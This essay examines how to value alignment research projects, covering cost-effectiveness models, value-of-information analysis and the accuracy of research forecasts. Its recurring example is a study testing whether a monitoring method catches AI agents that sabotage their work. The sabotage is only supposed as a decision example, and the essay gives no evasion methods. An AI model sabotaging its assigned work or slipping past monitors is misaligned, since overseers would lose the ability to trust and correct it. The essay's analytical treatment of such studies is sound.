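The social comes out about 74 times as cost-effective as the Trojan Detection Challenge. Most of the gap comes from cost per participant, which was roughly $15 for the social and $300 for the competition. When CAIS had entered only costs and attendance, the social was already 19 times as cost-effective. Weighting participants by type of researcher widened the gap about sixfold, since the social attracted many professors and the competition many engineers. Differences in relevance then narrowed it by about a third. Discounting and the other adjustments for time cut both totals about fourteenfold but hardly changed the gap.

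The benefits come from small assumed changes in what people study. CAIS estimated that the scientists, professors and PhD students in the competition would do research with an average relevance of 5.05 without it and 5.15 afterwards. An error of 2% in either number could eliminate the lasting benefit or double it. CAIS got these estimates by asking practitioners what they believed, and admits that this is not a robust method for such an important input. For the social, CAIS counted everyone who stayed for more than five minutes as an attendee. A reader who ran the code found an average of about 312 attendees, which makes the benefit roughly half a QARY each, or half a year of a scientist's research. The reader was surprised that $15 of hospitality could produce that much.

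Views about relevance can matter more than anything else in the models. CAIS found that switching between two plausible views of relevance could change a programme's estimated benefit by a factor of a thousand or more. The discount rate mostly changes the totals, but it can reverse the programmes' ranking when some produce research much later than others. Among the student programmes, the student group ranks first at very high discount rates and joint last at very low ones. The results for student programmes were fairly stable when CAIS roughly tripled the fixed costs other than labour or cut them to about a third.

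A high average also doesn't guarantee that additional money will be as effective. CAIS warns that socials are hard to scale up, so spending $1 million on them is unlikely to produce 29,000 QARYs. The two workshops differ only in $75,000 of prize money, which adds 110 QARYs. That is about 1,500 QARYs per $1 million, less than half the full workshop's average.

CAIS described its inputs as "first-pass guesses, not truths set in stone" and does not seem to have published a revision since. The ranking is a reasonable basis for considering cheap events that reach senior researchers, but the 74-fold gap is much too fragile to use as a measure of the programmes' relative value.

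### From research years to a single project

A QARY measures research work, whether or not it produces a finding. Suppose the same senior researcher, with ten times the average ability, would carry out projects A and B, both on topics ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Ignoring discounts, A's three weeks come to 6 QARYs and B's four weeks to 8. B scores higher only because it takes longer, even though its expected value is 20 units, compared with 35 for A.

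CAIS had good reason to stop at research years, because it is easier to find out how many people attended an event and what they worked on afterwards than to measure a change in the risk of catastrophe. But to value a single project, a modeller has to estimate the chance of a useful result instead of the time spent, and then estimate that result's adoption, risk reduction and harm. The QARY model also leaves out compute, which can be a large part of the cost of an alignment experiment.

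Sometimes a funder can avoid most of this. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* suggests looking for thresholds that would settle the decision, such as whether a project is clearly worse than another the funder could support instead. Suppose a funder rejects anything that yields less than 20 units per $1 million. With the other inputs unchanged, project A passes whenever the chance of adoption is above 12.5%. A funder who thinks the chance is between 20% and 40% doesn't need a more precise estimate.

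### Alignment in general or alignment to animals?

Dickens (2026), in *Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general*, used Squiggle to compare two research areas. Alignment in general here means getting a superintelligent AI to pursue any goal at all without killing everyone. Alignment to animals means making sure that goal includes animal welfare. Work on alignment to animals is useful only if someone solves alignment in general and the aligned AI would not be good for animals by default. In the model, the chance that someone solves alignment in general comes out at 12%. Dickens puts the chance that an aligned AI would be good for animals by default at 70%.

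Dickens assumes that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the total cost of solving the problem. His model favors alignment to animals because he guesses that the problem is 3 to 30 times cheaper to solve, and because he applies a multiplier of 1 to 10 for the further spending that early work attracts. Logarithmic returns would have given alignment to animals an enormous advantage, because almost nobody has spent anything on it. Dickens would have preferred to model the chance that extra money tips a problem from unsolved to solved, but he found the math awkward and gave every dollar proportional credit.

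The total cost of solving alignment, between $1 billion and $1 trillion, cancels out of the comparison. What remains is simple enough to check by hand. If both ranges are lognormal, their means are about 12.1 and 4.04, and the ratio of progress per dollar is

12.1 × 4.04 × 0.12 × 0.30 ≈ 1.8

in favour of alignment to animals. Dickens's simulation gave 1.7, with a 90% interval from 0.22 to 5.1. Using medians instead of means gives 1.1, so the advantage comes largely from the upper tail, and in a typical draw the two areas are nearly tied.

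When Dickens counted only benefits to animals, alignment to animals came out 2.7 times better. With the multiplier fixed at 1, alignment in general came out 1.5 times better instead. He had chosen the multiplier by intuition. He also thought the 12% should perhaps be 20%, which would raise the 1.7 to about 2.8. He was most uncertain about how bad a future with an aligned AI that neglects animals would be. He set its badness at 1% to 10% of the goodness of the good outcome, but thought 100 times that goodness could also be reasonable. Above 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 times, solving alignment in general would harm animals in expectation. Dickens concluded that the choice is a close call, which seems right given how easily the answer changes.

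### Are invented numbers better than none?

Trazzi (2025) asked in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* whether anyone had published cost-effectiveness estimates for AI safety charities, as GiveWell does for global health charities. One respondent said that rough estimates were possible, but that modellers would have to make up the inputs, readers would disagree about them, and changing them would radically change the results. They still thought such estimates were underrated.

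The best argument for these models is that other people can find the mistakes in them. The respondent had modelled a real research project, a benchmark called AnimalHarmBench, and someone who knew the project replied that it had cost about $30,000, roughly a tenth of the figure in the model. The student's career calculator used a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe and attributed it to the forecasting group Samotsvety. A member of the group pointed out that its published estimate was 25%, 33 times higher. The student had used a language model to find sources and could not work out where the 0.75% came from. If the student had written only that safety careers are very valuable, nobody could have made that correction. But neither error was visible from the result, and both models looked just as precise before the corrections as after.

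Correcting a model's inputs doesn't account for effects that the modeller left out. CAIS says that its models may miss, among other things, interactions between programmes, threshold effects and diffuse effects. A model might also miss that a project trains a researcher who does much better work two years later. Modellers can also bias a result unintentionally. Dickens's answer matched his prior intuition, and he says that he may have adjusted the inputs subconsciously. GiveWell's experience suggests that such errors tend to make estimates too optimistic, at least for charities. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* quotes GiveWell as finding more unwarranted optimism the further it looks into an estimate. GiveWell is also wary of formulas that have large errors and lack shrinkage, which moves noisy estimates towards the average of comparable projects.

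Writing in a personal capacity in Trazzi's thread, an Open Philanthropy employee who had previously worked at GiveWell doubted that estimates in AI safety would stay useful for long. Research areas can go in and out of fashion within a few years, while one of the studies behind GiveWell's work took eight years. Another respondent suggested estimating what an extra $1 million would do under one stated set of assumptions at a time, because people disagree deeply about the basics.

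Explicit models are probably most useful for comparing projects that share most of their uncertain inputs. If two estimates are each the product of five factors and share none of them, the 90% interval for their ratio spans a factor of about 1,450, which is wider than the interval for either estimate alone. If they share four factors, those cancel and the interval shrinks to a factor of 26. For example, a funder comparing two ways of detecting deception may be able to assume the same benefit from adoption for both and focus on which is more likely to work. Almost no factors cancel when the comparison is between a deception detector and a theory of agency.

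## What is a result worth when its use is to inform a later decision?

A cost-effectiveness model suits a project that produces a method for developers to adopt, but many alignment projects produce evidence instead. For example, testing whether a monitoring method catches AI agents that sabotage their work helps only if it leads someone to make a better decision, such as dropping a method that misses most of the sabotage. The *value of information* is how much having the evidence first is expected to improve that decision.

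The value of information is how much more utility an agent can obtain if it can observe something than if it can't, a definition for which *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) cites Ronald Howard. That paper belongs to a branch of AI safety theory that studies what an AI system gains from observing a variable, rather than how to choose research projects. *Decision frameworks for restoration & adaptation investment* uses the idea to value research on protecting the Great Barrier Reef. It traces the idea to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's work on statistical decision theory at Harvard in 1961. Ronald Howard's article *Information Value Theory* followed in 1966.

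### A new monitoring method

Suppose a laboratory is deciding whether to replace its monitoring method. The new one is worth 100 units if it works and −60 if it doesn't, perhaps because staff would trust it and stop checking by hand. Keeping the old one is worth 0. The laboratory gives the new method a 40% chance of working, so adopting it is worth

0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 60 = 4

Adopting the method has an expected value of 4, compared with 0 for not adopting it, so without more evidence the laboratory should adopt it. If the laboratory could learn for certain whether the method works, it would adopt the method only if it worked, for an expected value of 0.4 × 100 = 40. Perfect information is therefore worth 40 − 4 = 36.

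Real studies make mistakes. Suppose a study gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the method works.

| Study result | Chance of this result | Chance that the method works, given the result | Value of adopting, given the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 44% | 73% | 56.4 |
| Negative | 56% | 14% | −37.1 |

The laboratory should adopt the new method after a positive result and keep the old one after a negative result. The laboratory's expected value with the study is 0.44 × 56.4 = 24.8, so the study is worth 24.8 − 4 = 20.8.

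All of that value comes from the negative result. The laboratory already planned to adopt the method, so only a negative result would change its decision, and that would save it an expected loss of 37.1 units. A funder who valued the study by its chance of confirming that the method works would therefore misjudge its value.

If the prior were 20%, adopting would be worth −28, so the laboratory would keep the old method, and only a positive result could lead it to switch. If the prior were 90%, the method would still have a 69% chance of working after a negative result. That is above the 37.5% at which adopting breaks even, so the laboratory would adopt it whatever the result.

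| Prior chance that the method works | Best choice without the study | Value of perfect information | Value of the study | Result that changes the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Keep the old method | 20 | 6.4 | Positive |
| 40% | Adopt | 36 | 20.8 | Negative |
| 90% | Adopt | 6 | 0 | Neither |

The study has some value for any prior probability between about 13% and 71% that the method works, and is worth most, 22.5 units, at the break-even point of 37.5%. The laboratory wants the study because it doesn't know how likely the method is to work, but it needs that probability to calculate what the study is worth. Three careful researchers with priors of 20%, 40% and 90% would value the same study at 6.4, 20.8 and 0 units.

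A laboratory that trusts the three researchers equally could average their priors to 50%, which makes the study worth 14 units. If it doesn't want to choose one prior, it can calculate the study's value for every prior it considers reasonable. For priors from 20% to 60%, the study is worth between 6.4 and 22.5 units, so the laboratory can approve it at a cost of 5 and reject it at a cost of 25. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) develops a formal treatment of beliefs that are a set of probabilities instead of a single one.

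### The general formulas

Rothery, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Value of Information Analytical Methods*, give formulas that cover any number of options and unknowns. Let *d* be an option, θ everything the decision-maker is unsure about, and U(*d*, θ) the value of choosing *d* when the truth is θ. E takes an average over what is unknown, and max picks the best option. The *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI) is

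EVPI = E[max U(*d*, θ)] − max E[U(*d*, θ)]

The decision-maker learns the truth before choosing in the first term, but has to choose before learning it in the second. For the monitoring method, the first term is 40 and the second is 4.

Research usually resolves only some of the uncertainty. The *expected value of partial perfect information* (EVPPI) is the value of learning one parameter, θ₁, exactly:

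EVPPI = E[max E(U(*d*, θ) | θ₁)] − max E[U(*d*, θ)]

The *expected value of sample information* (EVSI) applies to a specific study that will produce data X:

EVSI = E[max E(U(*d*, θ) | X)] − max E[U(*d*, θ)]

Subtracting the cost of the study gives the *expected net benefit of sampling* (ENBS):

ENBS = EVSI − cost

A study's cost has to be in the same units as its benefit. Suppose the study of the monitoring method costs 10 units, for a net benefit of 10.8. A quicker study that is right 70% of the time is worth 13.2 units, and if it costs only 1, its net benefit is 12.2, so the laboratory should choose it even though it is less accurate.

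EVPPI helps to decide what to study. Suppose the new method works only if it detects sabotage, which has a 50% chance, and staff respond to its alarms, which has an independent 80% chance. Together these give the original 40%. Knowing whether the method detects sabotage is worth 30 units, and knowing whether staff would respond is worth 12. These values add up to 42 units, but knowing both answers is worth only 36, because a negative answer to either question is enough to rule the method out. The values of separate studies therefore can't simply be added.

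Resolving a large uncertainty can also be worthless if no answer would change the decision, as with the funder whose estimates of project A's adoption were all above the threshold. Here, adopting is the better choice whenever a working method is worth more than 90 units, so a laboratory that is sure it is worth more than that gains nothing from learning the exact value.

*Value of Information* (2017), which credits EVPI to Raiffa and Schlaifer, notes that EVPI is an upper bound on the expected gain from any new information. The laboratory can therefore use it as a first check and reject any study of the monitoring method that would cost more than 36 units, however accurate the study would be. A study that would cost less may or may not be worthwhile.

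### What happened when health funders tried it

Health research has gone furthest in using these formulas to set priorities. *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues, 2020) is a guide for decision-makers from a task force of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics. Rothery and colleagues wrote for the same task force. An analyst runs a Monte Carlo simulation of the treatment decision, then compares EVPI with the likely cost of research, uses EVPPI to find the inputs most worth studying, and picks the study design with the highest net benefit. Fenwick and colleagues warn analysts not to leave an input out of the simulation just because there is little evidence about it, since leaving it out has the same effect as treating its value as certain.

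A worked example compares three treatments, measuring net health benefit in years of healthy life. The best treatment on current evidence gives each patient an average of 13 years, but one of the others is better in three of the five simulated cases. Always choosing the right treatment would give an average of 15, so perfect information is worth 2 years per patient. For 100 patients a year over five years, this comes to 943 years after discounting, or $47 million at $50,000 per year of healthy life, and research to inform the choice isn't worth doing if it costs more than that.

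Carlson, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review*, tested the method on real decisions at SWOG, a US network that runs cancer trials. Their estimates of the value of nine proposed trials ranged from −$2.1 billion to $16.46 billion. SWOG's executive committee scored each proposal before and after seeing its estimate.

The committee changed its scores for eight of the nine proposals, six of them in the direction of the estimate. This is limited evidence that the estimates influenced the committee, because seven of the eight scores got worse and five of the eight proposals had negative estimates. A committee that made all eight scores worse would have matched the direction of five estimates. The proposals with the highest and lowest estimates both ended with a score of 4.00, on a scale where 5 is the worst. No recommendation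 changed between approve and reject, but the order of the proposals did change, so a committee with a fixed budget might have picked a different set.

The negative estimates are puzzling, because someone who uses information well can ignore it and be no worse off. Most were for trials of expensive drugs, whose expected health benefits were worth less than the cost of treatment. A decision-maker who counted that cost would reject such a drug, so the trial's value, before subtracting its own cost, would be at least zero. In the model, doctors apparently prescribed any drug that worked, even if it was poor value. Some researchers complained that drug prices were out of their control, so the team added a version without treatment costs, in which every trial had a positive value.

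Carlson and colleagues also describe an earlier pilot in the UK, where committees found the results interesting but did not change their decisions. Nobody seems to have measured how often funders follow such estimates. By the method's own standard, an estimate that couldn't have changed a funding decision was worth nothing to the funder. That standard may be too harsh for two small pilots, since the committees were new to the method. At SWOG, 42% of the members surveyed at the end supported adding the method to the review process, 41% were neutral and 17% disagreed.

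Wider adoption has been slow. Fenwick and colleagues say that people see the method as complex and hard to interpret, and think it leaves out some relevant uncertainties. Minelli and Baio (2015), in *Value of Information*, observe that health research priorities still come mostly from consensus among experts and other interested groups. Medicine also has large advantages over alignment for using the method, including recognised treatment decisions, patient counts and a common unit of benefit.

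### The closest work on AI risk

No one seems to have published a value-of-information calculation for a particular alignment project or safety evaluation. The closest work estimates the value of forecasting questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 24 experts and skilled forecasters to produce 75 questions about AI risk. Eight forecasters then estimated how likely the event in each question was and how much it would change their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

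According to a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, the most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and draw an ineffective response, which scored 6.34% of the maximum value of information. The best of ten popular questions from forecasting platforms, about whether an effort to align superhuman AI would succeed, scored 0.28%. Eight people's quick judgements about remote events can't support a precise ranking, but a gap of more than twentyfold suggests that popularity is a poor guide to how informative a question is.

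Finding informative questions is also hard for language models. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) had eight models propose events that might shift the odds on 293 prediction-market questions, then measured how far the markets moved when those events resolved. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 only narrowly beat a baseline that picked random times, and weaker models did not clearly beat it.

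Both studies measure changes in belief rather than improvements in a decision. Dai and colleagues define value of information as the expected fall in uncertainty, in bits. By that measure, the study of the monitoring method is worth 0.18 bits with a prior of 20% and 0.10 bits with a prior of 90%. Its value to the laboratory is 6.4 units in the first case and zero in the second. A funder who ranked safety evaluations by how much they would move expert opinion could easily pay for results that change no one's plans.

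Regulators face the problem more directly, because the EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate systemic risks. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) discuss how to weigh the information from an evaluation against its burden on the developer, but they call this an open challenge and give no formula. One of their examples is HonestCyberEval, a test that takes few resources to run and shows a model the section of code containing a security flaw. A model that fails even with this help probably can't find such flaws on its own, but one that passes might still fail in realistic conditions.

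Whether a lopsided test like that is useful depends on what the decision-maker would do without it. Suppose an easy test passes 95% of working monitoring methods and half of those that don't work. The test is worth 16 units to the laboratory with a 40% prior, which plans to adopt the method but would drop that plan if the method failed. It is worth nothing to a laboratory with a 20% prior, because that laboratory wouldn't adopt the method even if it passed.

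### Whose decision, and how many decisions?

Alignment research often has no named decision-maker. A foundation may pay for a study, several laboratories may read it, and a regulator may cite it two years later. Health research has a milder version of this problem. Fenwick and colleagues say that when research funders and those who pay for treatment are different bodies, they need to work closely together.

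A funder who is not the decision-maker has to predict the result from their own beliefs and the laboratory's response from the laboratory's beliefs. Suppose a funder with a 40% prior is considering the monitoring study, and three laboratories have priors of 20%, 40% and 90%. By the funder's own estimate, the study is worth 24.8 units at the first laboratory, 20.8 at the second and nothing at the third. It is worth most at the sceptical laboratory, which would otherwise not try a method that the funder thinks is worth trying. The total is 45.6 if the three laboratories decide separately, but it falls to zero if the funder has misjudged their beliefs and all three have already made up their minds.

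Different readers may also want different evidence. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that people worried about AI catastrophe ranked questions about alignment and alignment research as the most informative, while sceptics preferred questions about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful AI. A study of whether an alignment method works could therefore matter a great deal to a laboratory whose leaders worry about catastrophe but hardly at all to a sceptical legislator.

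One result can also inform many later decisions. In health, analysts multiply the value per patient by the number of patients who will face the choice while the evidence is still relevant. Fenwick and colleagues find that estimates can be highly sensitive to the length of this period, and that analysts often assume 10 to 20 years without clearly justifying it. Carlson and colleagues assumed 10 years.

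Ten years would be a very generous assumption for most evidence about AI systems. Suppose the laboratory faces the same monitoring decision with each new generation of models, and the study has a fixed chance *s* of still applying each time. Ignoring discounting, the study's total value is 20.8 / (1 − *s*). This is 41.6 if *s* is 50% and 104 if *s* is 80%, and few people could say with confidence which is closer to the true value.

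*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) provides a little evidence on how quickly such results go out of date. It uses 2,611 recordings of job interviews conducted by a commercial AI agent to estimate that the agent's reliability could have shifted as much by about five weeks after the last evaluation as it did at the company's largest update, even if the company had released nothing new. The uncertainty interval is 1 to 21 weeks, and the estimate concerns the agent's reliability in interviews, not its safety. Evidence about why a method works would probably stay useful longer than a score for one version of one agent.

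### Results that open new questions

The formulas assume that the decision-maker can list the options in advance, but research often adds new ones. For example, a study that finds the monitoring method failing may also show how to fix it. Suppose three in ten negative results lead to a new version that is certain to work and is also worth 100 units. This adds 0.56 × 0.3 × 100 = 16.8 units, which raises the study's value to 37.6. That is above the upper limit of 36 because the limit applies only to the choice between the two original options.

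A funder can include such a discovery only by guessing at its probability and value. Fenwick and colleagues accept that no analysis can incorporate unknown unknowns, but they see this as a reason to build models more creatively rather than give up on them. This advice works reasonably well for a test of a monitoring method. It is less useful for conceptual research, such as a theory of what it means for a system to have goals, where almost all the value may come from decisions that nobody can yet describe. An estimate based only on the decisions now under consideration would make such a project look close to worthless, mainly because it would leave those future decisions out.

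### When decision-makers ignore the evidence or overreact

Value of information is normally calculated for someone who uses the evidence perfectly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes this assumption explicit and then relaxes it, because people may misread, overweight or underweight what an AI system tells them. People may make the same mistakes with research results. If the laboratory with a 40% prior responds to a negative result only half the time, the study is worth 10.4 units instead of 20.8. If the laboratory responds only to positive results, the study is worth nothing, because the laboratory was going to adopt the method anyway.

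Zhang and Esposito prove a general version of this. If repairs to an AI agent can't depend on an evaluation's results, the evaluation has no gross value, however large or frequent, so its net value is minus its cost. This is also true if the company has fixed its repair schedule in advance. They conclude that a company can't judge its evaluation budget separately from its repair budget.

The company Zhang and Esposito studied scored recordings roughly every fortnight for five months but changed its agent's behaviour in production only three times. None of the recorded code changes cited an evaluation finding. Engineers may still have used the findings, since the company may have been saving up changes for a few large releases, and the parts of the agent that improved were mostly those the engineers had worked on. Without a comparable agent that nobody evaluated, Zhang and Esposito could not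 estimate what the evaluation programme was worth.

Commercial pressure could easily produce the same pattern in alignment. A laboratory that has announced a release date may discuss a bad monitoring result without acting on it. In the example, getting the laboratory to commit in advance to acting on a negative result would raise the study's value from 10.4 to 20.8 units, a gain equal to the study's value without the commitment. Health economists calculate this gain separately, as the value of implementation, so that a funder can compare paying for more evidence with paying to get existing evidence used.

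Overreacting to a result can be worse than ignoring it. Suppose the laboratory with a 90% prior drops the method after one negative result, even though the method still has a 69% chance of working. The laboratory then loses 13.2 units in expectation, so the study has made it worse off even before counting its cost.

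## How accurately do researchers forecast whether projects will succeed?

The value of the monitoring study depended on the laboratory's prior, and project A's value depends on a 30% chance of producing a working method. Someone has to estimate these probabilities before there are any results. Researchers in several fields have tested how accurate such estimates are by recording forecasts and comparing them with the outcomes. Nearly all of this evidence comes from outside alignment.

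### Forecasts of one's own work

Of the fields with a large set of forecasts, machine learning is the closest to alignment. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, surveyed people who had just submitted papers to the 2021 NeurIPS conference and asked how likely the conference was to accept each one. They received 9,907 forecasts, about 27% of those possible. Although they had told respondents that NeurIPS accepted about 21% of submissions over the previous four years, the median forecast was 70%, and the conference accepted 25.8% of papers.

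Authors' forecasts roughly matched acceptance rates up to about 35%. Above that, the forecasts were uncorrelated with acceptance, so papers given a 90% chance did about as well as papers given 40%. Fewer than 15% of forecasts were below 40%, so most were in the range where they didn't predict acceptance.

Rastogi and colleagues also calculated Brier scores, which average the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for acceptance, 0 for rejection). Lower scores are better. Forecasting 25% for every paper would have scored about 0.19. The most senior authors, whom the conference had asked to oversee its reviewers, scored 0.33.

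Authors were better at comparing their own papers. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the accepted paper higher 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One explanation is that authors use the probability scale differently, so that one person's 80% means the same as another's 50%. If so, a researcher's forecasts are of some use for choosing between her own ideas, but of much less use to a funder comparing applicants. Nobody could have predicted the decisions perfectly, since two independent committees disagreed on 23% of the papers that both reviewed.

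Meadows and Marquis (1968), in *Characteristics and Implications of Forecasting Errors in the Selection of R&D Projects*, compared forecasts with outcomes for 144 completed projects at five industrial laboratories. At two of the laboratories, staff estimated a project's chance of technical success before management approved it. At one, a chemical company, neither this estimate nor a similar one for commercial success usefully distinguished better projects from worse ones, although only 20 projects had data for testing the commercial estimate. At the other, an equipment manufacturer, projects with higher estimates succeeded more often, but the relationship was too weak for accurate predictions. The groups were too small to assess calibration well.

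These laboratories could only observe the outcomes of projects they had approved. If management had already rejected everything with poor prospects, the remaining projects would be similar and hard to rank. The estimates may therefore have helped screen out bad projects even though they were nearly useless for ranking the ones that were approved.

The cost forecasts were also poor. The best set of initial estimates explained only 25% of the variance in actual costs. At a second chemical laboratory, 38% of projects stayed within their estimates, but a quarter cost more than 2.4 times as much as expected. Unsuccessful projects overran by more than successful ones. The ratio of forecast value to forecast cost is therefore too high for a typical failure, both because the benefit is smaller than expected and because the cost is larger.

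Other companies had more success with subjective probabilities. *The validity of subjective probability of success forecasts* (Souder, 1969) repeatedly polled people at Monsanto's laboratories and found that changes in their forecasts could predict the fate of certain types of project. These changes can help a manager decide whether to stop a project, but they appear only after it has begun. *Calling the shots in R&D* (Balthasar, 1978) makes the stronger claim that subjective probabilities at the Swiss company Sandoz allowed reliable estimates of potential success five to ten years ahead.

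### Forecasts of other people's experiments

People with no stake in a result can also be badly overconfident. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017) asked 138 experts to forecast the results of attempts to repeat published mouse experiments. On average, the experts gave a repeat a 75% chance of again finding a statistically significant effect. None of the five repeats with reported results found one. If each had an independent 75% chance, all five would fail about once in 1,000 times.

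The forecasts of significance had an average Brier score of 0.55, far worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. The results can't be used to measure discrimination, the ability to tell successes from failures, because there were no successes. Five outcomes are also very few, however many people forecast them, and critics questioned whether the replications had followed the original methods closely enough. Experts who were more confident did worse. Specialists in an experiment's topic also scored slightly worse than other cancer researchers, though that difference could be due to chance.

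Behavioural scientists have done better at ranking experiments. DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, paid online workers to press two keys alternately for ten minutes and varied the incentives, with about 550 people in each version. They showed 208 academics the results of three versions and asked for forecasts of the other 15. A typical academic's forecasts had a rank correlation of about 0.4 with the results, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect ranking. The average of all the forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and smaller errors than 96% of the individuals. Even averaging five people's forecasts gave a large improvement.

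Undergraduates, business students and online workers ranked the versions as well as the academics did, but they predicted less accurately how hard people would work overall. Academics with more citations or experience working on the topic were no more accurate than other academics. The academics had expected highly cited experts to do better, which suggests that a funder might easily choose forecasters using criteria that don't predict accuracy.

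*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts about 100 projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast for a project was quite predictive of the actual effect. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, expertise in the field didn't help, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) also finds that behavioural scientists overestimate how well interventions work and how often published psychology replicates. Forecasting seems to be harder in AI research, where experts have picked the better of two ideas only slightly more often than chance.

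### A grantmaker's record

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has the most relevant record, because it funds alignment research and its staff make forecasts before a grant begins. *Internal Forecasts* says that the organisation began recording numerical forecasts in early 2016. When staff recommend a grant, they can add predictions to the write-up, such as a 60% chance that the grantee will hire analysts within three months or an 80% chance that the funder will want to renew the grant.

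Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reviewed 2,850 of these forecasts, 743 of which staff had so far scored as true or false. The forecasts were well calibrated over most of the range. Events that staff gave less than a 10% chance happened 12% of the time, compared with an average forecast of 6%. Events that they gave more than a 90% chance happened only slightly more than half the time, but there were just eight of them. Prieto later pooled all the forecasts above and below 50% and found only weak evidence of overconfidence.

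The forecasts were much less good at telling events apart. Their Brier score was 0.217, and because about half of the events happened, always saying 50% would have scored about 0.25. A Brier score can be split into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + *b*(1 − *b*)

Here *b* is the share of events that happened. Resolution measures discrimination: it is high when events with different forecasts happen at very different rates. For the grants, Prieto gives a resolution of 0.037, so the sum is

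0.217 = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250

The calibration error is tiny, but the resolution is only about 15% of the 0.25 a perfect forecaster would have achieved. According to a colleague Prieto cites, people can become well calibrated through reflection and training, but resolution requires gathering information about each case. Staff made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes.

This record probably overstates the forecasters' accuracy somewhat. Forecasters usually scored their own forecasts, and could have chosen easy events or judged ambiguous ones generously. Many forecasts that had come due still had no score because staff were waiting to see whether to renew the grant, so the 743 are not a random sample. Longer-range forecasts were no less accurate, but staff may have made them only about things that seemed predictable. GiveWell reviewed 198 resolved forecasts out of 660 that it made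 about its own grants between 2021 and 2023. It called its score reasonable but thought the exercise still needed a lot of work to be useful.

### Ranking well with the wrong numbers

Coefficient Giving's staff were well calibrated but discriminated poorly. Analysts at a Canadian programme for inventors did roughly the opposite, at least for a time. They spent five to seven hours on each new product idea, rated it on 37 characteristics and gave it an overall grade from A to E. *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success* (Åstebro and Koehler, 2007) compared the grades with inventors' later reports of whether they had ever sold the product.

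| Grade | Ideas, 1989–1993 | Share sold | Ideas, 1994–2001 | Share sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: recommended for development | 28 | 71% | 2 | 0% |
| B: may go forward, but needs more data | 38 | 24% | 36 | 17% |
| C: may go forward, with modest returns likely | 82 | 20% | 38 | 21% |
| D: doubtful | 341 | 4% | 383 | 7% |
| E: should stop | 70 | 1% | 6 | 0% |

In the first period, the grades distinguished successes from failures well. A randomly chosen success had a better grade than a randomly chosen failure 81% of the time, counting ties as half. But only 11% of all the ideas sold, and 103 of the 148 ideas with a C or better failed.

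Åstebro and Koehler conclude that the analysts' predictions were systematically too high. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on ranking, because the analysts gave grades rather than probabilities. The researchers estimated each idea's chance of getting at least a C and treated that as the analysts' forecast of success. An analyst who gave an idea a C may have meant only that it was worth part-time effort, so the analysts may have been less overconfident than they appear.

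A good record of past outcomes can correct poor calibration. Earlier ideas with a B had sold 24% of the time, so someone in 1995 who took a B to mean a 24% chance of success would have been reasonably close to the later rate of 17%. This correction can't restore a lost ability to tell successes from failures. The later figures imply that a success had a better grade than a failure only about 60% of the time. The analysts had almost stopped using A and E, and 26 of the 40 successes got a D. If a C or better counts as predicting that an idea would sell, and a D or E as predicting that it wouldn't, the later grades were right 81% of the time. Åstebro and Koehler describe this as still accurate, but predicting that every idea would fail would have been right 91% of the time.

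If every applicant states twice the true chance of success, multiplying the stated chances by the value of success still ranks the projects correctly. The pattern of overconfidence at NeurIPS is more damaging, because authors who said 40% had about the same success rate as authors who said 80%. A funder who believed them would wrongly treat the second group's projects as twice as valuable.

### Why forecasts are too high

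Åstebro and Koehler attribute overprediction to people judging a case by its details and neglecting how similar cases usually turn out. The inventors' programme had a large library of past reviews, but analysts used it to find a few comparable ideas, not to count how many had sold. People make a similar mistake about their own plans, called the *planning fallacy*, when they imagine the work going as intended and underestimate how long it will take or what it will cost. A plan with five independent steps, each 90% likely to work, has only a 59% chance of working.

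The cancer replication team, for example, set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers and completed 50 from 23 papers (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021, *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*). Among other obstacles, the data they needed to calculate the original effect sizes were public for only four of the 193 experiments.

Telling people the base rate may not be enough to fix overconfidence. NeurIPS authors were given the acceptance rate, and their median forecast was still a 70% chance of acceptance. Each may have thought their paper was better than average, which could be true for some of them but not for all.

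Advocacy is another possible cause. *Managerial Differences in Assessing Probabilities of Technical Success for R&D Projects* finds that people's relationship to a project affects the probability they give it. Applicants have a reason to give high probabilities, and so do grant investigators who want a grant approved. The NeurIPS authors had less reason to exaggerate because Rastogi and colleagues had promised that nobody would see their forecasts during the review, though some may not have trusted this promise. But the cancer experts had no project to sell and were still far too optimistic, so advocacy can't be the whole explanation.

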